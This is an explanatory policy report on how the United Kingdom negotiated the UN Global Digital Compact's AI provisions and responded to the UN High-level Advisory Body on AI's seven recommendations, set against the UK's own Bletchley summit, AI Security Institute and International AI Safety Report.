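# The United Kingdom and the UN's plans for governing AI: the Global Digital Compact and the High-level Advisory Body on AI

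## What did the UN propose on AI, and who speaks for the UK there?

The Global Digital Compact ("the Compact") is a non-binding agreement on digital technology that the member states of the United Nations adopted in New York on 22 September 2024. It covers internet access, data, online harms and human rights as well as artificial intelligence. On AI, the member states agreed to create a UN panel of scientists and a recurring UN meeting on how to govern the technology. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had appointed a group of experts called the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence ("the Advisory Body"). It published seven recommendations three days before the Compact was adopted, and the first two call for a panel and a meeting much like those in the Compact.

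The United Kingdom negotiated the Compact as one of 193 member states and could press for changes to its wording. No state had a seat on the Advisory Body, so the UK could only respond to what the experts wrote.

### Where the Compact came from

In 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, member states promised to improve digital cooperation. Guterres responded with a long plan for reform, the United Nations report *Our Common Agenda* (2021). One paragraph proposed that governments, companies and civil society agree on a Global Digital Compact at a "Summit of the Future". Most of that paragraph was about connecting more people to the internet, keeping the network from fragmenting and giving users a say over their data. AI came last, in a single sentence suggesting that the Compact could also promote regulation of AI in line with "shared global values".

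Two years later AI was one of three main themes. Guterres complained in the United Nations policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (2023) that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot. Digital Watch's running history of the talks, *Global Digital Compact*, lists an expert advisory body on AI among the brief's actions.

The General Assembly usually appoints two ambassadors, called co-facilitators, to lead a negotiation like the one on the Global Digital Compact and draft the text. Rwanda and Sweden led the consultations from October 2022, and Zambia replaced Rwanda a year later for the negotiations. On 1 April 2024, Sweden and Zambia issued the zero draft, the first full text for states to negotiate, and delegations went through it in readings on 5 April, 2 May and 16 May.

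According to Digital Watch, the zero draft included an international scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue on AI governance. The Advisory Body's final report came out more than five months later, so the negotiators cannot have taken those two ideas from it, though they could draw on the Body's interim report of December 2023.

### What kind of text it is

The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a resolution of the General Assembly. Such resolutions are political promises, and a state that ignores one breaks no treaty. The Assembly can, however, create UN bodies by its own decision, so the non-binding Compact could still lead to an actual panel. This took one further resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which states adopted without a vote in August 2025. The Compact also leaves out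 military uses of AI. The third revised draft, United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), already confined its commitments to "the non-military domain".

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. The UK's veto comes with its permanent seat on the Security Council, which had no part in the Compact. But the co-facilitators wanted consensus, meaning adoption with no state insisting on a vote, and chairs usually seek this through a "silence procedure". They circulate a text with a deadline, and if nobody objects in time, the text stands. If a delegation objects, it "breaks silence", and the chairs have to reopen the draft or persuade the objector to accept it. The third revision of the Compact was circulated under this procedure. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024), delegations broke silence repeatedly on the Summit's texts before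 adoption. A delegation that cares a great deal about one phrase can therefore delay everyone, which gives the chairs good reason to offer it new wording.

Russia found the limit of this on the morning of the Summit, when its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, tabled an amendment stressing non-interference in states' internal affairs. ABC News, in *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*, reported that Guterres had three speeches ready, one in case the outcome was unclear. The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 states, moved that the Assembly not vote on the amendment. The motion passed with 143 votes in favour, 7 against and 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes. Russia could only dissociate itself from the consensus, and TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted Vershinin as extending this to the Compact. Guterres called the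 result the first "truly universal agreement" on governing AI, a generous description given Russia's objection. A state like the UK had more useful leverage during the months of drafting, when the chairs still needed every delegation to refrain from objecting.

### The Advisory Body and its British members

The idea of an expert body on AI dates from a 2020 UN roadmap. Guterres announced the body's creation on 26 October 2023, a few days before the UK held an AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, he chose the members from more than 2,000 nominations, and the body had 39 members from 33 countries. The terms of reference provide for the same total, made up of 38 members and a "member Secretary". All served in a personal capacity.

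The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists only one member under the United Kingdom, Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton. Her entry in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* records that she co-chaired the UK government's AI Review of 2017, sat on its AI Council and still advises the government. Other members had looser British ties. James Manyika, a Google executive who co-chaired the body and was listed under Zimbabwe, is a visiting professor at Oxford. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian, co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and was once an investor director of DeepMind, the London AI company.

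Several governments had serving officials in the group, including a minister from the United Arab Emirates, a Spanish secretary of state and Singapore's chief AI officer, but the UK had none. Members served in a personal capacity, so even these officials did not bind their governments, and Hall's membership does not mean the UK endorsed what the group wrote.

### The two reports

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence published an interim report in December 2023. It set out principles for any new institution, such as grounding it in the UN Charter and human rights law, and the functions the institution might need to perform. Before publishing the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024, the body's members received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 specialist sessions with over 500 participants. Their list of consultations includes a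 workshop at the Royal Society, the UK's science academy. In a survey of 348 experts on AI risk, 17 respondents were British nationals, the largest group after the 72 Americans.

The experts argued for new institutions mainly because the existing ones left many countries out. They counted which countries had joined each of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the declaration from the Bletchley summit. Seven countries, including the UK, were party to all seven, and 118 were party to none. The second figure is stronger evidence than the first, because one of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, the group of large, rich democracies, so only the G7's seven members could have joined them all. On either figure, the UK was among the countries that the existing arrangements served best, so it needed a UN forum less than most.

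The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence recommended seven institutions or mechanisms. It described its text as a "majority consensus" and did not expect every member to endorse every point. The table compares each recommendation with what member states agreed in the *Global Digital Compact*. "Adopted", "weakened" and "left out" describe how closely the two texts match, not whether the recommendations influenced the Compact, because most of the Compact was in draft before the experts reported.

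| Recommendation | What it would do | What the Compact provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. International scientific panel on AI | Publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on its uses for development, and extra reports on new dangers | **Adopted.** States will "establish, within the United Nations" an independent, multidisciplinary panel |
| 2. Policy dialogue on AI governance | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare rules, discuss the panel's reports and share news of serious AI incidents | **Adopted, with less detail.** States will "initiate, within the United Nations" a Global Dialogue, with no fixed frequency |
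| 3. AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and technical standards, and find the gaps | **Weakened.** A call for standards bodies to work together, with no exchange |
| 4. Capacity development network | Link training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs | **Weakened.** Partnerships and existing UN mechanisms, with no new network |
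| 5. Global fund for AI | Collect money and contributions in kind, and spend them on computing, data and tools for countries without them | **Weakened.** The Secretary-General is to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" |
| 6. Global AI data framework | Set common definitions and principles for AI training data, including where it comes from and how people may use it | **Left out.** The nearest thing is a working group on data governance in general |
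| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other bodies and advise the Secretary-General | **Weakened.** A request for a proposal on an office for digital technology as a whole |

The UK and others later argued over what the Compact's wording on the panel and the Global Dialogue allowed. The panel is to promote scientific understanding through "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments", and it must draw on existing national and international work. This wording does not give it power to inspect companies or recommend laws. The Global Dialogue is to involve "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", a UN term that includes companies, academics and campaigners, and to meet in the margins of existing UN conferences. Both cost little, whereas most of the proposals that shrank needed money or touched work that other organisations already did, such as technical standards.

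### The agency the experts did not propose

The terms of reference had invited the experts to make detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI, but they declined. Their final report said that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. They therefore proposed a small office, which they described as "glue", in recommendation 7.

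The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence considered existing institutions as models for governing AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and countries accept its inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear power. The advisory body argued that this works because nuclear weapons need particular materials, are expensive to build and are difficult to hide. AI does not share these features, and companies hold much of the most powerful technology. CERN, the European physics laboratory, shows how states can pool money and equipment, but AI research is more dispersed than particle physics. The UN's aviation and shipping agencies can separate civilian uses from military ones fairly easily, but nobody can do that with general-purpose AI.

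Even so, the experts named developments that might justify an agency: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems whose actions nobody can trace to a person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence". They also accepted the main objection to their caution, that AI moves so fast that a response to a visible threat may come too late. In response, they proposed that the scientific panel commission research on the question and that the policy dialogue collect reports of incidents. This is a weak safeguard, because neither body would have any power to act on what it learned. The experts acknowledged this when they left any decision to start a formal process to member states.

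### Who speaks for the UK

Two departments in London share responsibility for the UK's work on AI at the UN. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), the foreign ministry, runs the UK's missions, or permanent embassies, to the UN. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) makes AI policy at home and supplies most of the expertise. British diplomats negotiated the Compact at the New York mission, which handles the General Assembly. The Geneva mission deals with the UN's technical and human rights bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union, its agency for telecoms. Geneva also hosted the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. Ambassadors in either city speak for the whole government when they are on the record, but British academics and companies that take part in UN consultations do not.

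Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, partway through the negotiations, and Keir Starmer replaced the Conservative Rishi Sunak as prime minister the next day. David Lammy became foreign secretary and Peter Kyle took over at DSIT. By then delegations had finished all three readings of the zero draft, and eleven weeks remained before the Summit. British positions on the early drafts are therefore those of the Conservative government. Labour ministers accepted the final text and were in office when the Advisory Body reported.

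## What did the UK ask for in the Compact, and what did it get?

From its first submission in 2023, the UK wanted a Compact that set up no new UN structures, but it did not get this. The adopted Compact provides for two new bodies on AI, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, though on a smaller scale than the first draft proposed. The UK got more of what it wanted on internet governance and on keeping technical standards for AI outside UN control, but many other governments had asked for the same things.

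### The submission of April 2023

The UK sent its views to the UN on 28 April 2023, eleven months before the Compact had a draft. The UK government's *United Kingdom Contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) covers AI in the tenth of its eleven sections and gives far more space to human rights, the internet and the 2.7 billion people who were still offline. The UN had not yet proposed a panel or a dialogue on AI for the Compact, so the UK took no position on either. It did set a general rule that would cover both, which was that the Compact should "avoid creating new structures" and should not repeat discussions already under way at the UN. The UK argued that the landscape was crowded and that new institutions would distract from carrying out what governments had agreed.

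The UK made at least one exception to this rule. On data, it asked the UN not to write a detailed framework of norms or found new institutions, but it also proposed that the UN pilot a data-sharing hub where verified researchers could get good datasets for work on development. So the UK could accept a new UN project with a narrow practical use, even though it objected to standing bodies and rule-making.

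On AI, the UK wanted the Compact to follow its domestic approach. Its white paper on AI regulation relied on existing regulators to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest harmful decisions. The UK wanted the Compact to promote a "proportionate, risk-based approach" that manages risk according to the context in which AI is used. Under this approach, a system that sorts job applications would need close oversight but one that sorts holiday photographs would not, even if both used the same technique. The UK offered its own principles and those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as reference points. It also wanted countries to share methods for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy.

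The UK asked for the whole Compact to address human rights, including the sections on individual policies. It also defended the multi-stakeholder model of internet governance, in which engineers, companies, academics and civil society take part alongside governments. It singled out the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a UN meeting designed only for discussion, without votes or binding decisions. It wanted the negotiation to be equally open, and suggested that people from outside government attend the talks and perhaps join a drafting group. The co-facilitators later offered only periodic online meetings to update stakeholders, which governments could observe.

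Finally, the UK wanted two subjects left out because other UN groups were already dealing with them. One was lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. The other was cyber security, where the UN had a committee drafting a cybercrime treaty and a working group on how states should behave online. Russia agreed with the UK on little else, but it also asked for cyber security to be left out. At the UN consultation on 29 February 2024, its delegate cited the same two groups and said that attempts to erode their mandates were unacceptable.

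### The consultations of February 2024

The record of what British diplomats said in the sessions comes from Digital Watch, a website that follows digital policy. Its AI system produced the transcripts and summaries from recordings, and the site warns that it cannot guarantee their accuracy. Some errors are easy to spot. The summary of the UK's speech on 12 February refers to "G-PAY", which is probably the Global Partnership on AI, or GPAI. In another session, a speaker is recorded as saying that states should "already" discuss new bodies if they fill gaps, but clearly meant "only". The records are good evidence of the UK's position but less reliable for its exact words.

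According to Digital Watch's summary of the UK's statement on 12 February, the UK called for secure, ethical and reliable AI systems, and for an inclusive, evidence-based understanding of AI's risks that drew on the OECD, GPAI and its own AI Safety Summit. This was close to the purpose of the future Scientific Panel, but the UK pointed to work outside the UN. The UK also thought it was too early to choose mechanisms for carrying out the Compact. It wanted states to agree on the content first, and said they could then start from existing mechanisms. The United States was blunter that day and opposed any new institutions in the Compact.

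On 29 February delegations discussed an outline in which the co-facilitators had left the chapter on AI as a placeholder. Other UN discussions on AI were still going on, and the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject three weeks later. The G77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, questioned the placeholder and insisted that General Assembly resolutions on AI must not pre-empt the Compact. The UK did not mention AI. Most of its statement, according to the UN session transcript, was about structure. It wanted the Compact to be short and direct enough to reach people outside the UN, with specific actions under each high-level objective and clarity about who was to take them. It suggested using the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN's long-running process on digital development, to deliver the Compact. It also wanted to keep digital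 issues out of the parallel talks on the Pact for the Future, to avoid negotiating them twice.

### The reply to the zero draft

The co-facilitators presented the zero draft on 5 April 2024. The transcript of that session in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024) contains the UK's fullest public response to the UN's plans for AI during the negotiation. The British delegate said she was shortening the statement and would make the full version available, so the written text may include points missing from the transcript.

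She began by calling the draft a valuable starting point with well-balanced principles, and said the UK liked its focus on practical commitments. She welcomed the multi-stakeholder approach but asked that the Compact explicitly support it in internet governance. The UK wanted more specific commitments on the barriers facing underserved groups, such as women and girls and people with disabilities. It welcomed the section on human rights and suggested including them throughout the Compact to reflect their link with sustainable development. It also asked for more detail on a proposed UN service that would advise governments and companies on human rights and technology.

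Her tone changed on AI. The UK only "noted" the proposals, which in diplomatic usage commits a government to nothing, and called them ambitious and detailed. Echoing earlier speakers, she said that decisions on future governance should be based on evidence. States would need more detail and substantive discussion before establishing permanent structures under the UN, "such as the Scientific Panel and an annual global dialogue". The UK would also have to think further about pursuing common definitions and standards for data and AI through the UN, which she said "may not be the best focus of our collective energy".

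The UK ended its statement by addressing follow-up. It remained convinced that states should start with existing mechanisms and strengthen them where necessary. It asked for "compelling evidence" to justify new funds, platforms and structures, to reduce duplication and stay consistent with wider UN reform.

The UK wanted supporters of the new bodies to make the case for them, and it wanted the details before the decision. It did not reject the idea of a panel or a dialogue, but it named no condition that would settle the matter.

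### Where the UK was typical and where it was not

Almost every Western government that spoke on 5 April warned of duplication, several more sharply than the UK. According to Digital Watch's transcript of the session, Canada was "deeply concerned" by the scope and scale of the new institutions and asked for a map of existing initiatives. Switzerland called part of the follow-up plan an unnecessary new architecture and wanted five paragraphs reworked in depth. It also asked for a gap analysis before any discussion of new entities for AI. Japan wanted to match each commitment to an existing institution first, and pointed out that the UN was short of cash. Australia would discuss new mechanisms only where they filled clearly identified gaps. The United States asked for rigorous analysis behind any recommendation on UN governance of AI, and preferred to support existing UN bodies.

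The G77 and China, represented by Uganda, instead wanted a leading role for the UN in AI governance and thought the draft's proposals were a good basis. China, in its own statement, said the UN should be the main channel. But the group thought new bodies were worth considering only if they filled gaps or reinforced existing arrangements, given their cost. The UK used similar wording, but the two sides disagreed about whether a gap existed, since most developing countries were outside the AI initiatives that the UK had joined. Costa Rica went further than anyone, asking where governments would take the decisions that a panel and a dialogue were supposed to inform, and wanted a dedicated body for research and development in emerging technologies.

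The UK named both the Scientific Panel and the dialogue as structures that needed more discussion first, while most of its allies objected to new bodies in general terms. The EU was also sceptical of new entities, but said it looked forward to discussing the panel in more detail. The UK was therefore cooler towards the panel than the EU, though less categorical than the United States had been in February.

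The UK's doubt about definitions and standards was less unusual. The EU also thought bodies elsewhere might be better equipped to develop standards, and said that some were already very advanced in defining AI and assessing its risks. Canada asked what the draft's references to AI safety and standards meant. The UK's objection went a little further because it also covered data.

The UK also differed from others in not mentioning the Advisory Body in its statement as delivered. The EU, Canada, Australia, China and a group of small states led by Singapore all looked ahead to the Advisory Body's final report, and Canada and Australia said the Compact should not pre-empt it. The UK argued for delay on general grounds of evidence and detail, so the report alone would not have answered that argument.

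### How the AI paragraphs changed

According to the co-facilitators' summary on 5 April, the zero draft proposed several measures on AI besides the panel and the dialogue. It would call on standards bodies to harmonise their work and provide help for countries with less capacity. The Secretary-General would set up a global fund for AI and emerging technologies, open to public, private and philanthropic money. The draft also proposed a new office to coordinate the UN's digital work and a high-level review meeting every two years.

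By 26 June the co-facilitators had reached the second revision, rev2, and had changed the fifth objective from "govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity" in the zero draft to "enhance international governance" of AI and emerging technologies. "Enhance" allows for governance that already exists, in national law or in groups such as the OECD. This suited the UK and others who wanted the UN to add to that work rather than take it over. In the adopted version, the objective covers only AI.

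One change in rev2 went against a British preference. A principle in the zero draft had called for AI systems that are "reliable, explainable and inclusive", but the co-facilitators removed "explainable" from that paragraph and added "effective human oversight". Explainability, meaning that people can find out how a system reached its decision, was among the principles the UK had put forward in 2023.

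The adopted Compact kept both the panel and the dialogue but dropped the dialogue's annual schedule. It requires the Scientific Panel to draw on existing work, which partly addresses the worry about duplication. It replaced the global fund with voluntary financing, and the two-yearly meetings with a single high-level review in the General Assembly session that opens in 2027. It left standards to the standards bodies, and states asked those bodies to cooperate on "interoperable" rather than harmonised standards. Interoperable standards can differ as long as systems built to them work together.

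The Compact also left the panel's membership and working methods to later talks. The UK had wanted a detailed discussion before any decision to set up permanent bodies, but these talks came after states had committed to creating the panel.

### Human rights, the internet and cyber security

The UK's other requests had mixed results. On human rights, the co-facilitators strengthened the title of the third objective, which in rev2 refers to a digital space that "respects, protects and promotes human rights". They did not take up the UK's suggestion to include human rights throughout the objectives on connectivity and the digital economy. They also removed a sentence from the zero draft that recognised human rights as "enablers of sustainable development", a link the British delegate had stressed. The proposed advisory service was weakened as well. The zero draft had asked for a formal proposal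 for the General Assembly to consider, but in rev2 states only took note of work by the UN human rights office "within existing resources".

From the UK's point of view, the wording on internet governance got worse in rev2, where states reaffirmed "multilateral and multistakeholder approaches". "Multilateral" here means between governments, and defenders of the existing model fear that such language gives states a claim to take over. In the adopted Compact, states recognise that internet governance must continue to be "global and multi-stakeholder in nature", which is very nearly the explicit endorsement the UK had requested in April.

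Cyber security stayed in the Compact. The zero draft had treated strong standards and skills as a condition for safe online trade. The co-facilitators kept that idea in rev2 but limited it to "the non-military domain", which left the conduct of states in cyberspace to the working group the UK had named. Autonomous weapons also fell outside the Compact, because it does not cover military uses of AI.

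### From the last drafts to the Summit

No British statement on the AI paragraphs has turned up from the later readings or from the Summit of the Future in September. That period includes the weeks after the change of government in July, so there is no public evidence that Labour ministers pressed for different wording from their predecessors. Nor is there evidence that they had come to support the two bodies, since joining a consensus only means not blocking the text.

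The UK very probably sided with the majority in the 143 to 7 vote that set aside Russia's amendment, because the motion protected a text it was prepared to accept. This is an inference, since the totals do not show how the UK voted. The amendment was not about AI, so even a confirmed British vote for the motion would not show the UK's position on AI.

The table compares six British requests with the outcome. A match does not show that the UK caused the outcome, because other governments made similar requests in nearly every case and the co-facilitators did not publish reasons for each change. Establishing British influence would require something like a record of the UK proposing particular words that then appeared in the next draft.

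| What the UK asked for | What the adopted Compact provides | Result | Who else asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new structures, and more discussion before permanent AI bodies | A Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue "within the United Nations", with the details left to later talks | Mostly refused | The US, Canada, Switzerland, Japan and Australia, in general terms |
| No push for common AI definitions and standards through the UN | Standards bodies are to cooperate on "interoperable" AI standards | Largely met | The EU |
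| AI governance that is proportionate, risk-based and tied to context | A balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach, without the UK's model of relying on existing regulators | Partly met | The EU, on risk |
| Explicit support for multi-stakeholder internet governance | Internet governance must continue to be "global and multi-stakeholder in nature" | Met | The US, the EU, Japan and Colombia, among others |
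| Human rights throughout the text | A guiding principle for the whole Compact and a section of their own | Partly met | The EU and the Netherlands, among others |
| Cyber security and autonomous weapons left out | No military matters, but some commitments on civilian cyber security | Met on weapons, partly met on cyber security | Russia, on cyber security |

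## How did the UK respond to the Advisory Body's proposals?

The British government appears never to have replied formally to the Advisory Body. Searches of the government's website, Hansard (the record of debates in Parliament) and ministers' written answers found no reply to the interim report of December 2023 or to the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. There may be one in evidence to select committees, which was searched least thoroughly. The UK had no duty to reply, because the Advisory Body was advising the Secretary-General.

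The remaining record of the UK's response consists of scattered speeches and answers, most of them about other subjects. In the same period, the UK was building its own AI institutions, and its ministers said much more about those.

### What ministers said about the two reports

The nearest thing to an official UK response came in February 2024, when the Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* after consulting on its AI white paper. The government wrote that it would work closely with the Advisory Body and was "closely reviewing" its interim report. It also recognised the value of UN discussions, given the UN's "unique role in convening a wide range of nations". Its list of plans for 2024 did not include publishing the result of the review.

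The Advisory Body held a workshop at the Royal Society later that month. The Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* lists the hosts as the Society, the Advisory Body and Responsible AI UK, a research programme, so the workshop was not a government reply either.

The best opportunity to comment on the Advisory Body's final report came on 29 January 2025, at a London debate on its recommendations. Feryal Clark, the Labour minister for AI, was on the panel. In the published summary, Clark talks about AI in British public services and calls safety and opportunity "two sides of the same coin", but does not address any of the seven recommendations. The summary covers only some of the points raised, so she may have said more. On the same day, the UK government published the first full International AI Safety Report, which it had commissioned.

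### The seven recommendations

In a Lords debate on 29 January 2026, the Labour minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the UK had "shaped the passage" of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, the two UN bodies that match the Advisory Body's first two recommendations (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). She did not say what the UK had changed. A government can shape a new body by limiting it as well as by promoting it, so her remark does not show that the UK had come to agree with the experts. She also did not mention the Advisory Body, although the United Nations traces the panel to that body's recommendations as well as to the Compact.

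We found no UK position on the other five recommendations. The table therefore lists the UK's position on each recommendation separately from its closest statement on the same subject. The statements from April 2024 were about the Compact's zero draft, not the Advisory Body's proposals.

| Recommendation | UK position on the record | Nearest British statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Questioned the zero draft's version, later claimed a part in creating the UN panel | "Shaped the passage" (January 2026) |
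| 2. Policy dialogue | Questioned the zero draft's version, later claimed a part in creating the Global Dialogue | "Shaped the passage" (January 2026) |
| 3. Standards exchange | None found | Support for an "industry-led model" of technical standards (February 2024) |
| 4. Capacity network | None found | British money for AI research labs in Africa (December 2024) |
| 5. Global fund | None found | "Compelling evidence" needed before any new fund (April 2024) |
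| 6. Data framework | None found | Doubts about common definitions and standards for data through the UN (April 2024) |
| 7. AI office | None found | A general preference for existing mechanisms (April 2024) |

The statements in the right-hand column do not amount to refusals. The proposed standards exchange, for example, would have left the writing of standards to the existing bodies, so a government could support industry-led standards and still join it. British spending on African labs is equally compatible with supporting a UN network and with preferring to do without one.

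Ministers came closest to returning to the subject of standards on 23 June 2026. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a bishop asked whether the UK was pressing for common standards on labelling the origin of AI-generated content, ahead of the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The minister replied that the UK would share its best practice through such dialogues so that global standards could be based on the British approach. She did not commit to any particular standard or to a UN role in setting one.

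### What the UK was building instead

In July 2023, three months before Guterres announced the Advisory Body, the UK held the Security Council's rotating presidency and convened the Council's first meeting on AI. In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, set out four principles: AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient. He said the British approach built on existing work by UNESCO, the OECD, the G20 and others. He announced a summit on AI safety for the autumn but did not propose a new UN institution.

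Deputy prime minister Oliver Dowden took a more urgent line at the General Assembly in September. In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*, Dowden (2023) warned that AI could help people carry out cyber attacks or undermine biosecurity, and that humans could lose control of it. He argued that regulation usually follows a technology, but that this time governments had to develop the rules alongside it. He called for "a new form of multilateralism" because some technology companies had as much influence as countries, and said that the summit would start it. He also admitted that governments might not yet know which forums should settle these questions.

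The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In a written statement to Parliament, the junior technology minister Paul Scully (2023) reported that 28 governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement to work together to understand the risks of the most advanced AI. The EU also signed. Companies at the summit agreed to independent testing of their next models. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had published their safety policies beforehand at the UK's request. Participants disagreed about which risks to prioritise, and some raised disinformation and inequality.

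The UK also used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce that, according to Hansard (2023), had £100 million in government funding. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyber attacks. It is not a regulator and does not certify systems as safe, but it works with developers to fix problems it finds. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By January 2026, according to Lloyd, it had tested more than 30 models and was coordinating an international network of similar bodies whose members include the United States, the EU, Singapore and Kenya.

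### The International AI Safety Report

The UK's closest equivalent to a UN scientific panel also came out of the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair a review of the evidence on advanced AI. Bengio had also joined the British taskforce and the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. An interim version of the review appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

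An advisory panel of nominated experts comments on the drafts. According to the membership page of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the 30 countries that the UK invited to Bletchley, plus the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominate the experts. The UK therefore largely decided which governments had a voice in the review when it chose its guests in 2023. These governments include China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, but Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African states.

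The nominees cannot dictate the text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that the writing team had full discretion over the content and that the advisory panel gave only technical feedback. The UK's control is administrative. Staff of the AI Security Institute run the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, and the British Crown owns the copyright.

The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. It assesses what these systems can do, the risks from misuse, malfunction and wider social disruption, and methods for managing those risks. Like the UN's Scientific Panel, it does not recommend policies. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the panel's work. They dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025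 edition had covered. This leaves more of the everyday harms of AI for the panel to cover and reduces the duplication that the UK had worried about in 2024.

### Small forums or the UN?

Speed is the most obvious advantage of the British approach. Bengio's team published its interim report six months after the summit, while the UN took eleven months after adopting the Compact just to agree on the rules for its panel. Dowden had argued in 2023 that even an annual meeting would be too slow for a technology that changed from day to day.

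Small forums can also get more direct access to AI models. Companies let the AI Security Institute examine their models, sometimes before release, and it can share its findings with the UK's security agencies. Dowden argued that companies should not "mark their own homework" and that only nation states could offer reassurance on the most serious threats to national security. None of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations would have given the UN a similar ability to test models.

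The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but a UN forum with 193 members can still lack the cooperation of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Newsday reported that the General Assembly's vote on the Scientific Panel was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, and that an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

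The Advisory Body's reply begins by pointing out that 118 countries had joined none of the seven initiatives it sampled. They included 48 of Africa's 54 countries, 44 countries in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 in Latin America and the Caribbean. All 29 countries in the UN's Western group had joined at least one. Two of the seven, the Bletchley Declaration and its successor from Seoul, came from the summit series that the UK had started.

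The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence drew two conclusions from this. The first was that everyone should, in fairness, have some say in the rules because AI affects everyone. A UN press release quoted by IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, warned that the impacts of AI "risk being imposed on most people" without their having a say. Guterres, in *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board’s Report ‘a Crucial Milestone’*, spoke of power concentrated in a small group of countries and companies. The second conclusion was that, because AI crosses borders, a ban on some dangerous use would fail if developers could move to a country that had never agreed to it. The experts also thought that the agendas small groups chose for themselves neglected matters such as access to computing power and discrimination against marginalised groups.

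The UK had a response to the figure of 118 countries. Scully told Parliament that the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration represented a majority of the world's population and economy, which is plausible given that China and India were among them. The figure of 118 gives Tuvalu and Ethiopia equal weight, despite their very different populations. Draft slides on the Advisory Body's work, published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, also show that only nine of the 118 were among the top 60 AI nations. But these points about size and technical strength do little to address the experts' main concern, which was countries that have to live with AI systems designed elsewhere.

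British ministers could also point to their spending on AI for development. At Bletchley the UK pledged £38 million towards an £80 million programme, focused on Africa, with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others. James Kariuki, the UK's deputy ambassador in New York, said in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* that by December 2024 the UK had given £58 million to research labs in six African countries. That is a substantial sum for one donor, but the Advisory Body estimated the need at between $350 million and $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind. The British total was a little over $70 million, about a fifth of the lower figure for a single year. There is some reason to doubt that a UN fund would do better, since the Advisory Body itself noted that an existing UN development fund had raised just $83,155 from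 private companies since 2017.

The experts accepted that selective groups were "understandable at an early stage", while governments were still experimenting, but they disagreed with the UK about how long that stage should last. They wrote that existing groups could admit new members, but perhaps not fast enough to keep up with the spread of AI, so the argument about speed can also be made against small forums.

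The British case is the stronger one on testing models and reviewing evidence quickly, since neither task needs all 193 UN member states. It is weaker on rules, because ministers themselves wrote in their February 2024 white paper response that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country", and countries that took no part in the early discussions have less reason to adopt rules that others designed.

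Small forums have not reliably kept the leading states together either. The UK declined to back the declaration from the February 2025 Paris summit. The minister Lord Vallance explained in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States also did not sign it, and is not on the 2026 Safety Report's list of nominating governments.

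### Did Labour change the tone?

Kariuki addressed the Security Council on 19 December 2024, five months after Labour took office and three months after the Advisory Body reported. He was warmer towards the UN than the Conservatives had been in their speeches. He paid tribute to Guterres for helping "to shape the international response", listed the Compact as significant progress alongside the British summits, and mentioned a Chinese-led resolution on helping poorer countries with AI. He wanted to narrow digital divides. He said nothing about humans losing control of AI, which had been one of Dowden's main themes.

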